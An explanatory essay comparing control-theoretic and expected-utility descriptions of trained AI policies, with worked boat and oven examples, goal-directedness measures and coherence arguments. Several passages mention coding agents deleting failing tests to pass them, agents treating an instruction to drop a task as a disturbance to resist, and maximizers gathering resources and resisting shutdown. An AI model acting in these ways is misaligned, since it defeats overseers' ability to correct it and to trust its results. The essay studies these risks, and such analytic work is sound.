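# Whether trained policies are better described as error-correcting controllers or expected-utility maximizers

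## What do the two descriptions say about a trained policy?

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns what a system has observed so far into its next action. For a chess program, the observation is a board and the action is a move. For a program that writes software, the observation is a long text and the action is more text, some of which a computer then runs as commands. Engineers choose a neural network with many adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, sets them. The policy is whatever rule those numbers end up encoding.

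People who work on AI safety describe a trained policy in two ways. In the first, it is something like a thermostat: the situation sets a target, and the system acts to close the gap, then stops. In the second, a capable enough policy acts as though it gave every outcome a score and picked the action with the best average score. The two descriptions can agree about nearly everything a system does in familiar conditions, but they differ on what it will do in unfamiliar ones or once its task is over.

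Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts in an environment, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The algorithm pushes up the expected return, which is the reward summed over an episode and averaged over the ways the episode might go. The training algorithm is therefore a maximizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which a designer or training process shaped a thing from any goal the thing itself pursues. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, though the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper also points out that once training ends, the policy's actions no longer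 depend on the training objective. Knowing how a policy was trained therefore does not settle whether the policy itself maximizes anything.

A language model, which on its own only produces text, becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program shows the model everything that has happened so far (the context), the model writes a request to open a file or run a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model goes again. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, put this in two lines:

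a(t) ~ π( · | c(t))

c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t))

The policy π draws an action a from the context c, the world returns an observation o, and a rule f combines the context, action and observation into the next context. In a control-engineering reading of this loop, the policy is the regulator and the tool results are its feedback.

### Feedback controllers, single and stacked

A feedback controller compares a sensed quantity with a reference value, or setpoint, and acts to shrink the difference. That difference is the error signal. In a thermostat the sensed quantity is the temperature and the reference value is wherever the dial points. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, a physics teaching page, works through the case of an oven. The simplest controller runs the heater at full power when the oven is too cool and cuts it when the oven is too hot. A proportional controller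 does something finer and sets the heater's power to

W = P × (setpoint − oven temperature)

where P is the gain, the number of watts supplied per degree of error. Take a gain of 100 watts per degree and a setpoint of 180 °C. At 170 °C the heater gives 1,000 watts, and the power falls as the gap closes. It never quite closes, though. If the hot oven leaks 500 watts, the temperature settles at 175 °C, because at 180 °C the controller would supply no heat at all. A higher gain narrows the shortfall, but too high a gain makes the temperature overshoot and swing. Engineers usually get rid of the shortfall by adding a term that accumulates past error.

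This arithmetic contains no list of options, no probabilities and no point at which the work is finished. The oven leaks heat whenever it is hot, so the controller has to keep working for as long as it is on. William Powers, who spent decades applying control theory to human and animal behaviour, insisted that a good control system mostly maintains a goal state, and that it appears to an observer to be "working toward" a goal only while it recovers from a large disturbance. People who say that a controller reaches its target and stops are thinking of a target that, once reached, needs no further work to maintain.

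In Powers's perceptual control theory, whole organisms are built out of such loops. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) reprints a 1973 article that illustrates this with a soldier standing at attention. If someone pushes his arm sideways with a force that ought to lift it by 30 degrees, it moves by only one degree. His muscles are cancelling the push, which is good evidence that he is controlling the position of his arm. If he is then ordered to point at a passing helicopter, his arm still resists a brief shove, but over several seconds it drifts upward and sideways as the helicopter approaches. A second loop is now controlling the angle between his arm and the line of sight by changing the first loop's reference value. The output of a higher loop is the setpoint of a lower one, so the higher loops explain why the soldier does something and the lower ones explain how. *The Take Control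 Course*, a paper on group therapy that borrows the theory, gives an office example in which "being successful" sets the goal of meeting deadlines, which sets the goal of staying late tonight.

Wang and colleagues propose the same two-level design for language-model agents. A fast inner loop would keep the agent on its current goal, for instance by periodically putting the original instructions back into the context. A slow outer loop would revise the goal or ask a person when the inner loop kept failing. They propose this because current agents drift during long jobs, as the instructions get buried under error messages and intermediate results. Some models also repeat a plan without taking in the latest result, a failure Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. A thermostat always responds to its thermometer, whereas these agents can fail to respond to feedback, so describing them as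 controllers is to some extent an idealization.

### What a failing test sets off

A coding agent is an example of a context-triggered controller. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, describes the usual cycle: the agent writes a patch, runs the tests, treats the error messages as feedback, criticizes its own work and revises. In the controller vocabulary, the sensed quantity is the list of failing tests, the reference value is an empty list, and the action is an edit to the code. Unlike an oven's loop, which runs all day, this one runs because a failing test appeared in the context. If the context had contained a user's question instead, the same policy would have started a different loop with a different target, and the test results would not have affected it.

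A context-triggered controller is a policy made of loops like these, with no fixed goal that they all serve. In Powers's hierarchy, by contrast, the highest reference values are inherited. They specify the conditions an organism needs to survive, and every lower goal ultimately serves them. A coding agent could have stacked loops, changing a line to make a test pass and making the test pass to repair the program, without a top-level goal that stays the same from one job to the next.

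Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, holds that control systems control what they sense, and that any effects they do not sense are side effects of that control. This raises a problem for the coding agent, which can empty its list of failing tests by deleting the failing test instead of repairing the program.

### Expected utility

The rival description comes from the theory of choice under risk. A utility function gives each outcome a number that expresses how much an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over everything the action might lead to, of the outcome's probability times its utility:

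EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An expected-utility maximizer takes the action for which this sum is highest.

Suppose ten tests are failing. A cautious patch is certain to fix eight of them, while a rewrite has a 70 per cent chance of fixing all ten and a 30 per cent chance of fixing none. If utility is the number of tests fixed, the patch has an expected utility of 8 and the rewrite 0.7 × 10 = 7, so an expected-utility maximizer chooses the patch. If the program is worthless until every test passes, so that fixing all ten has a utility of 1 and anything less has a utility of 0, the patch scores 0 and the rewrite 0.7, so the maximizer chooses the rewrite. Its choice changes only because the utilities differ. A simple controller uses neither probabilities nor utilities, and just detects the ten failures and starts fixing one of them.

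The definition allows any utility function. The objective can be bounded, such as "all ten tests pass", which can be fully met, or open-ended, such as "earn as much money as possible", where more is always better. Most of the worry about maximizers concerns open-ended objectives.

### Selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because the training algorithm is the optimizer above it. Evan Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that they had defined optimization "in a very mechanistic way".

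"Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves behaviour out of its definition of an optimizer because any system's behaviour maximizes some objective, such as one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else. Even a brick maximizes an objective of this kind, so finding one reveals nothing about the system. An objective that the network consults when it chooses is more interesting, because it continues to steer the network outside the situations it was trained on. In the paper's toy example, an agent is trained in a maze where every door is red and is rewarded for reaching a door. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may competently navigate to the red objects. The paper assumes in a footnote that internal search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective. It calls this assumption reasonable, but says it is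 unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski replied that the definition left out too much. He splits optimization into two clusters, selection and control. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, generates and scores one candidate after another. It can continue indefinitely, because only the last answer counts and a bad candidate wastes only time. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and each turn of the missile's fins affects the outcome and changes which turns are possible next. Control is harder to measure because the alternative flights never happen. An observer can compare a selection process's output with a random candidate, but has to construct the comparison for the missile. The observer may also have to infer the missile's goal, since a controller need not represent its goal internally.

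Demski's examples grow gradually more sophisticated. A bottle cap has no sensors and essentially no moving parts. A thermostat corrects what it senses. A plant achieves complex results in a complex environment without containing an explicit target. A guided missile may use a simple world model to track what it is chasing but compute its course from a formula, in which case it has no goal by the 2019 definition. A chess program is a controller because it must play a single game well, move by move, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of continuations. Demski says that putting selection inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful one. He thinks systems become agent-like somewhere below the level of the chess program.

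His best attempt at distinguishing selection from control is that only the final result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. He does not claim that this line is clean, and he offers natural selection as a counterexample, since it is clearly selection but every result seems to count as it happens. By the end he half suspects that the two terms describe kinds of analysis more than kinds of object.

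John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws the distinction differently, by whether the system compares its options in the world or in a model of it. Someone who wants the heaviest rock below a certain weight can try the rocks one by one on a balance, or can weigh them all first, type the weights into a spreadsheet and search there. The search procedure is the same in both cases. The spreadsheet can also answer later questions, including ones nobody had thought of during the weighing, but unlike the balance, it can go out of date. If that is right, the practical difference between a planner and a thermostat is that the planner's model can be used for tasks that arise after the model is built.

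### Mechanism and behaviour

A good deal of confusion comes from conflating what computation happens inside a policy with which description predicts what the policy does. The chess program searches, and "it will play a move that helps it win" predicts its moves well. If a second network is trained to copy those moves without searching, the same sentence predicts its moves just as well, to the extent that the copy is good. Conversely, a system can search and still not do what its goal would predict. A route planner with an old map searches for a route and sends the driver to a demolished bridge. A commenter under Demski's post points out that search takes place within a system's model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the system may fail to optimize anything outside it.

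The two questions therefore call for different evidence. Finding out whether a policy plans requires looking inside the network for candidate plans and comparisons between them. An experimenter can find out which description predicts the policy's behavior by disturbing the policy, as Powers did with the soldier, and observing how it responds. In the example of the ten tests, a maximizer that counts fixed tests should switch from the patch to the rewrite once the rewrite's chance of success passes 80 per cent, while a controller that always begins with the first failure on the list will not change its behavior.

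Wentworth remarks that planners and thermostats both steer part of the world into a smaller set of states, which he takes to be equivalent to maximizing expected utility "in a God's-eye model". If the label "expected-utility maximizer" fits anything that steers, then applying it to a trained policy gives us little information until someone specifies the utility function and uses it to predict a choice nobody has yet seen.

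### Who holds which view, and why it matters

Wang and colleagues argue most plainly for describing language-model agents as controllers. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) also extends control theory across five levels of agency, from a fixed control law to a system that constructs its own objectives as it operates. Both are frameworks for design and analysis, which is weaker support than evidence that trained models already work this way. Among alignment researchers, the closest view is that training tends to produce homeostatic agents, which keep things within bounds and seek nothing more. The best-known advocate of the maximizer description is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose account of optimization Demski was analyzing. The main support for that description is a family of coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices fit no utility function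 must accept losses it could have avoided.

The difference matters in practice when a system's goal conflicts with a person's. Someone who wants the room at 18 degrees is in conflict with a thermostat set to 22, but the conflict is limited to one room's temperature, and the person can change the setting. An open-ended maximizer always has more to gain, whatever state the world is in. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help with almost any open-ended goal, so the conflict could arise anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues worry about "extremal actions" well outside what the designers had in mind.

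Controllers can still do harm. Demski thinks a controller that does no search could be severely misaligned, though not through plotting. A controller also opposes whatever disturbs the quantity it controls, including people. If an agent's reference value is "task complete", it may treat an instruction to drop the task as another disturbance. The thermostat comparison is reassuring because a user can set a thermostat's target. Powers observed that engineers put a machine's reference value on the outside for this purpose, while an organism's is inside. An experimenter who wants a volunteer to hold a cursor on a mark can only explain and persuade, since the volunteer could hold it an inch to the left instead. A language-model agent's instructions look like an external setting, but whether changing them changes the agent's target depends on its training.

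## Can one policy be both a feedback controller and an expected-utility maximizer?

It can, and an example with one variable is enough to show it. Suppose x is the distance in metres between a boat and the middle of a channel. At each step a policy chooses a push u, and the boat moves by that amount:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The designer wants to stay on course and save fuel, so she assigns each step a penalty of x² + u² and looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty over all future steps. Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic regulator problem. Utility here is the negative of the total penalty, so a policy that minimizes the penalty also maximizes utility.

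The solution takes a few lines. Guess that the lowest possible total, starting from x, is P × x² for some constant P. The best push then minimizes

x² + u² + P(x + u)²

which is the cost of this step plus the lowest possible cost from wherever the boat ends up. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −[P/(1 + P)]x. Putting that push back into the expression has to return P × x², which happens only if P² = P + 1. The positive solution is P = 1.618, and the best policy is

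u = −0.618x

This is a proportional controller, like the oven's, with a setpoint of zero and a gain of 0.618. A boat that starts 10 metres out goes to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56. The oven settles short of its setpoint because it loses heat, but nothing comparable acts on the boat, so its error shrinks toward zero. The rule contains no utility function and compares no options. The designer used the costs to find the gain, but somebody who found 0.618 by trial and error would have built the same policy.

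Expected utility is a theory about uncertainty, and the example so far has none, but adding some makes surprisingly little difference. *The Power of Linear Controllers in LQR Control* (2020) gives a 1960 theorem by Rudolf Kalman for the case where a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, hits the boat at every step. The policy with the lowest expected cost is still linear, and its gain doesn't depend on the strength of the wind. The wind does raise the long-run cost per step, which is P times the variance of the gusts, or 6.47 for a variance of 4. The controller therefore maximizes expected utility in the full technical sense without representing any probabilities. It also never finishes, even though the lowest possible cost is zero, because the wind keeps moving the boat.

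### A controller that no ordinary cost explains

With a gain of 1.5, the boat goes from 10 to −5, then 2.5, then −1.25, so it swings from side to side but settles. Any gain between 0 and 2 makes it settle in this world. But an observer cannot explain the new controller as a maximizer by changing how much each term matters, because no weights q and r in the penalty q × x² + r × u² produce a gain of 1.5. The same derivation gives a gain of P/(r + P). Since P cannot be negative, that fraction never exceeds 1, and it reaches 1 only if pushing carries no penalty (r = 0).

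The reason is clear from the first move, when the controller applies a push of 15 and the boat lands 5 metres past the middle. A push of 5 would have landed it 5 metres short, which is just as far from the middle, and the future from there would mirror the original. The squared push would have been 25 instead of 225, so an agent that cared only about distance and fuel would never overshoot.

Kalman asked the general question in a 1964 paper, "When is a linear control system optimal?" Ordinary optimal control finds the policy that minimizes a given cost function, and Kalman wanted to know whether a given policy minimizes any such function. For controllers that act continuously instead of in steps, he found that a stable one is optimal if and only if its "return difference" has a size of at least one at all frequencies. An engineer measures the return difference by cutting the loop, feeding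 in a signal at the cut and comparing it with what comes back. A size of at least one means that the feedback never amplifies the disturbances it is supposed to suppress. Every positive gain passes this test in a continuous version of the boat, because without steps there is no overshooting, so whether a controller counts as a maximizer depends partly on the world it acts in.

*Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) uses a computational version of Kalman's test, in which a computer searches for weights and a value of P that satisfy a short list of equations. For the boat with a gain of 1.5, the equations require P to be −3r, which is impossible. Palan and colleagues wanted to copy an expert controller from a few noisy demonstrations. Plain curve-fitting sometimes produced unstable controllers. When they required the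 copy to be optimal for some quadratic cost, without specifying which, it never had infinite cost in their small random test system. So the claim that a controller is optimal for some cost can be informative, as long as the cost must come from a restricted class.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Without the restriction the claim is empty. Let the observer use a cost that also multiplies distance by push:

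(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

The observer has restated the policy as a cost, the squared difference between the action taken and the action the policy prescribes. This cost is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so a gain of 1.5 is now optimal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the general form of the trick in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy at all, and let h be the whole history of the world so far and a an action. Define

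U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy collects 1 at every step and any other policy collects less, so it maximizes U perfectly. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximize expected utility, though neither has an obvious goal. The same problem led Hubinger and colleagues to leave behaviour out of their definition of an optimizer. Shah also concludes that if every system maximizes some utility function, then the argument "capable systems maximize utility functions, and maximizers are dangerous" would prove that the twitching robot is dangerous.

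A policy is harder to describe trivially as maximizing a utility function if that function depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on how it got there. But Shah thinks such functions leave out too much of what people care about, and that an AI system need not have one. He grants that a system that explicitly stores and consults its utility function would probably pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Such a function has to be simple enough to store, and simple utility functions tend to be about something recognizable.

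A policy also doesn't determine a unique reward. In "Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning" (2000), on working out a reward from behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many rewards make the same policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The boat example shows that the ambiguity remains even when such trivial rewards are excluded. Within the family q × x² + r × u², a gain of 0.618 fixes the ratio of q to r. But in still water, the cost 4x⁴ + u⁴ also gives exactly u = −0.618x, although it penalises being far off course noticeably more heavily. With several state variables, Palan and colleagues point out, the quadratic cost behind a given linear policy is not unique even up to scale.

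More data of the same kind will not help, because both designers' boats move identically. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh on when behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The agent must observe everything relevant, maximize its utility and generalize perfectly to new environments. The experimenter must also be free to design those environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

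### What "better described" has to mean

We cannot choose between the two descriptions by how well they fit past behaviour, because a list of everything the system has done fits perfectly, and so does a utility function built from that list. It is more useful to compare short descriptions by how well they predict behaviour in conditions that were not used to write them.

For the boat with a gain of 0.618, the two candidate descriptions are "push back 0.618 of the distance" and "minimize the total of x² + u²". They are about equally short, and they predict the same behaviour with the original engine. Suppose the boat then gets an engine four times as strong, so that each unit of push moves it four metres. A maximizer that knows about the new engine cuts its gain to 0.236 and takes the boat from 10 metres to 0.56 in one step. The fixed rule sends the boat from 10 to −14.7, then to 21.7, and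 eventually into the bank. A single trial would therefore show which description is better, provided that the policy can detect the new engine. A maximizer that couldn't detect it would make the same mistake as the fixed rule.

Someone who favors the controller description can account for a policy that retunes its gain by adding a second loop that does the retuning. This is legitimate and common in engineering. But each added loop, such as a third for when the boat takes on cargo, makes the description longer, while the maximizer description stays one line long. If the policy never retunes, defenders of the maximizer description have to add assumptions to explain why.

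### Agents and devices

Researchers have tried to quantify this kind of comparison. They usually start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes this stance as increasingly useful for AI agents and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a system has them.

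Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two families of explanation. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system pursues it fairly competently. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_device is that probability averaged over all the candidate mappings. In the most general version, a candidate whose description is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. A long list of special cases therefore gets very little weight, which is how the method avoids Shah's twitching-robot problem.

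A thermostat's description as a device, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as short as its description as an agent, "keep the temperature near the setting". This is why Dennett treated the thermostat as the simplest artifact that could support talk of goals. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without the program's search procedure, so it is entirely reactive. But its description as an agent, "it wants to win at Go", is far shorter than its description as a device, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The same would be true of the network that copies a chess program's moves.

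Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could be any table that picks a direction from the last move and whatever is directly in front. There are 24 such situations, which gives about 10¹⁴ possible tables. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon, and made mistakes at some rate. The numbers below measure how badly each family predicted the path, so lower is better, and a gap of 1 shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

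| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns to green (agents keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (agents may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

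The direct route gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. Even the clumsy route to the blue balloon is strong evidence for an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and few reactive tables would get there.

The path that changes direction is the most relevant example for trained policies. Orseau and colleagues' method strongly favors the device description of this path if an agent must have one fixed goal. When agents can switch goals for a small penalty per switch, the method favors the agent description of the same path by an even larger margin. A context-triggered controller changes targets in much the same way. So a verdict of "agent" from this method does not establish that a policy has a fixed goal, unless the comparison included alternatives that can switch goals or targets.

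An agent's description is short partly because the observer supplies the planner that turns a goal into moves. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by putting the planner inside the device's program, so if only length counts, the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the time their planning takes. They suggest correcting for this by doubling the length penalty on goals. This is reasonable, but the observer chooses the size of the penalty, and Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective.

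### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

A second measure drops the contest with devices and asks how far a goal improves on guessing. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, illustrate it with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and steps one way or the other. Given a utility function U, they build a range of model mice that pursue U with every possible level of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single choice, the models have the form

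m(d | s) ∝ exp(β × EU(d | s))

where s is what the mouse sees, d is its move and β is its competence. At β = 0 the model moves at random, and as β grows it becomes a perfect maximizer. The score of a policy π is then

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the policy's decisions D, n is the number of moves available at each decision, and E averages over the policy's actual behaviour. The score is how much better the best model mouse predicts that behaviour than a uniform guess does.

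A mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the utility is +1 for cheese and −1 for none. The best-fitting model has β = log 2 and also goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is −0.50, while a uniform guess has an average of log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding the cheese every time is not accidental either, and they note that one could attach a minus sign to the score.

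The measure avoids the triviality problem by letting the observer specify in advance what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are essentially three candidate utility functions, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it, or doesn't care. If it may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very insightful to score a language model against the text it outputs. For a coding agent, the utility function would have to depend on something the text affects, such as the state of the files.

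They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the edge. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell toward zero. They then kept the policy optimal and made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four squares along each of two edges. The score for the true reward fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best fit the policy's behavior. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function favoring those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did. This is an example of the reward ambiguity described earlier.

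The measure is of limited use for choosing between controllers and maximizers because its baseline is a random policy. The boat controller with a gain of 0.618 is the unique optimum for its cost function, so a version of it with a finite set of pushes would get the top score, as would a planner that worked out each push from scratch. A high score therefore rules out aimless behaviour but doesn't distinguish the two. The score also covers only the situations in which the experimenter measured it. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different first move takes them to different parts of the world. They suggest that true goals might be the ones that still predict behaviour when conditions change, but leave this to future work.

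### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their cases are technical. If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good at getting it, so a random mouse is indistinguishable from a cheese-seeking one. The same is true if the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. These cases don't seem very damaging. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a policy scores zero for anything it cannot affect, and zero is the right score when the mouse has no chance to show a preference. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest available score, which is true, but only means that a different experiment is needed.

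They also complain that such measures don't distinguish an agent that can't reach a goal from one that isn't pursuing it. They credit Tom Everitt and colleagues with a possible remedy, which is to test an agent's abilities separately and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

A harder problem is deciding how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might or might not accept cream cheese, or cheese tomorrow. Each added detail defines a different goal, and observations of one mouse in one grid are consistent with a great many of them. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a policy can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A high score for reaching the cheese therefore can't show that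 cheese is the mouse's final goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other main argument concerns settings with more than one agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's rule for choosing moves, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that the measures become intractable in the settings people worry about, where agents deal with humans and with each other. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective even if it is very hard to compute.

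They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different internals can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it did no better than chance. The experiment shows that one way of reading goals from weights can fail, but it is weak evidence about large networks, where researchers usually examine the network's activity during a task. They concede that their type of classifier may be to blame, although a more flexible one also failed.

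*The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on AI systems and human override, replies briefly to the general worry that attributing goals is only interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This is a large concession, because it replaces a plain fact about how goal-directed a system is with a fact about how well a stated goal predicts it. But the concession matters little if the aim is to compare two descriptions. Once two people have written down "fixed gain of 0.618" and "minimizes x² + u²" and agreed to fit the bigger engine, the boat's course tests both descriptions, however either person interprets the system. The question of how finely to specify a goal becomes manageable in the same way, since an experimenter can replace the cheddar with cream cheese and watch what happens. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves fairly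 comfortable with using the measures as practical tools when the assumptions are stated openly. They propose watching agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints, which is close to testing predictions in new conditions.

### Gambles

Unlike a controller, an expected-utility maximizer can choose between any gambles, including ones it has never encountered. Suppose someone offers to place the boat either 5 metres from the middle for certain or, depending on a coin toss, at 0 or 6.5 metres. The controller's rule, u = −0.618x, can't choose between these offers because it only takes a distance and returns a push.

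The observer cannot fill the gap by inferring a utility function from the rule, because the two designers described earlier have different utility functions and their boats still behaved identically in every calm-water trial. Future cost is proportional to x² for one designer and to x⁴ for the other. With x², the certain 5 metres costs 25 and the coin toss averages 21.1, so the coin toss is better. With x⁴, the figures are 625 and 893, so the certain 5 metres is better. Wind would also make the boats behave differently, because adding noise changes the optimal gain for the x⁴ cost but not for the x² cost. This is why Shah says the content of expected-utility theory lies in its treatment of probabilities. In a world without chance, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking.

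An engineer can build a controller that handles gambles by adding a way to represent a range of possible results, a way to look ahead, and a rule for deciding which range is closer to the reference value. One simple design keeps its current plan, simulates one alternative at a time, and switches when the alternative has a clearly smaller error. It can start acting on a mediocre plan immediately, which is useful when time is short. But if two plans are nearly equal, it keeps whichever came first, so its choices depend on the order in which the options appeared, whereas a maximizer's choices can depend on order only when options are exactly tied.

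The reference value can also be a probability distribution, with the error measuring how far the predicted distribution is from it. *Math for AI safety* presents a framework of this kind alongside the usual one based on utility functions. A goal in this framework is a distribution over what happens, and both learning and acting minimize quantities built from surprise, meaning the improbability of events. This is sometimes equivalent to maximizing expected utility. For example, if the goal distribution is a bell curve centred on the middle of the channel, the surprise of being at x grows with x², so minimizing average surprise is the same as minimizing the quadratic cost.

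However, reducing error is not always equivalent to maximizing expected utility. For example, a scheduler might have to give one machine to one of two users, with equal chances for each as its reference value. Giving the machine to either user for certain leaves an error, while tossing a fair coin leaves none, so this controller strictly prefers the toss to either outcome. No expected-utility maximizer with a utility function over who gets the machine could have that preference, because the expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of the two outcomes and can't be larger than both. We could make the behavior fit by counting "the first user got it after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "the first user got it", but that makes utility depend on the history of the decision, and a utility function over histories can fit any behavior.

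## Do coherence arguments show that capable agents maximize expected utility?

Coherence arguments start from a modest assumption, that a capable agent doesn't give up things it wants for nothing, and end with a strong conclusion about how it makes all its choices. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to behave roughly like the rational agents of economics. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, defends a similar view with informal examples. Their case, together with the conclusion about risk that people usually draw from it, runs roughly like this:

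1. A sufficiently capable agent does not follow dominated strategies. (One strategy dominates another if it leaves the agent better off in some respect the agent cares about and worse off in none.)
2. An agent whose choices fit no expected-utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
3. So the choices of a sufficiently capable agent fit some expected-utility function, and we should model it as an expected-utility maximizer.
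4. Expected-utility maximizers tend to gather resources and to resist shutdown.
5. So we should expect sufficiently capable agents to do the same.

Premise 4 is the earlier worry about open-ended goals, which Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends to most goals.

### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she is holding a mushroom slice and will pay one cent to swap any slice for one she prefers. A trader offers her three swaps in turn:

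mushroom → pineapple → onion → mushroom

She now has the slice she started with and is three cents poorer. Repeating the cycle a hundred times would cost her $3, and she would have done better to refuse every offer. This is called a money pump. No utility function can describe her preferences, because it would have to satisfy U(onion) > U(pineapple) > U(mushroom) > U(onion), which would make U(onion) larger than itself. The cents can stand for anything she values, including the time she spends swapping. Any consistent ranking would protect her, so the argument doesn't determine which pizza she should prefer.

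Yudkowsky moves from rankings to quantities with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant when the hospital could have used ten more machines, he has given up 30 lives to save one. To avoid such waste, he has to spend as though a life had a fixed price, taking the options that cost less per life and refusing the ones that cost more. This is only approximately true, since he may not be able to afford a large option that is good value. The argument is only about his spending, so Robert may never think of such a price and may be horrified by the idea.

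Probabilities come in through the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on choice under risk. In Yudkowsky's version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the preference for the certain million requires

U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m)

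and the preference for the 45 per cent chance requires

0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m)

Doubling both sides of the last line gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

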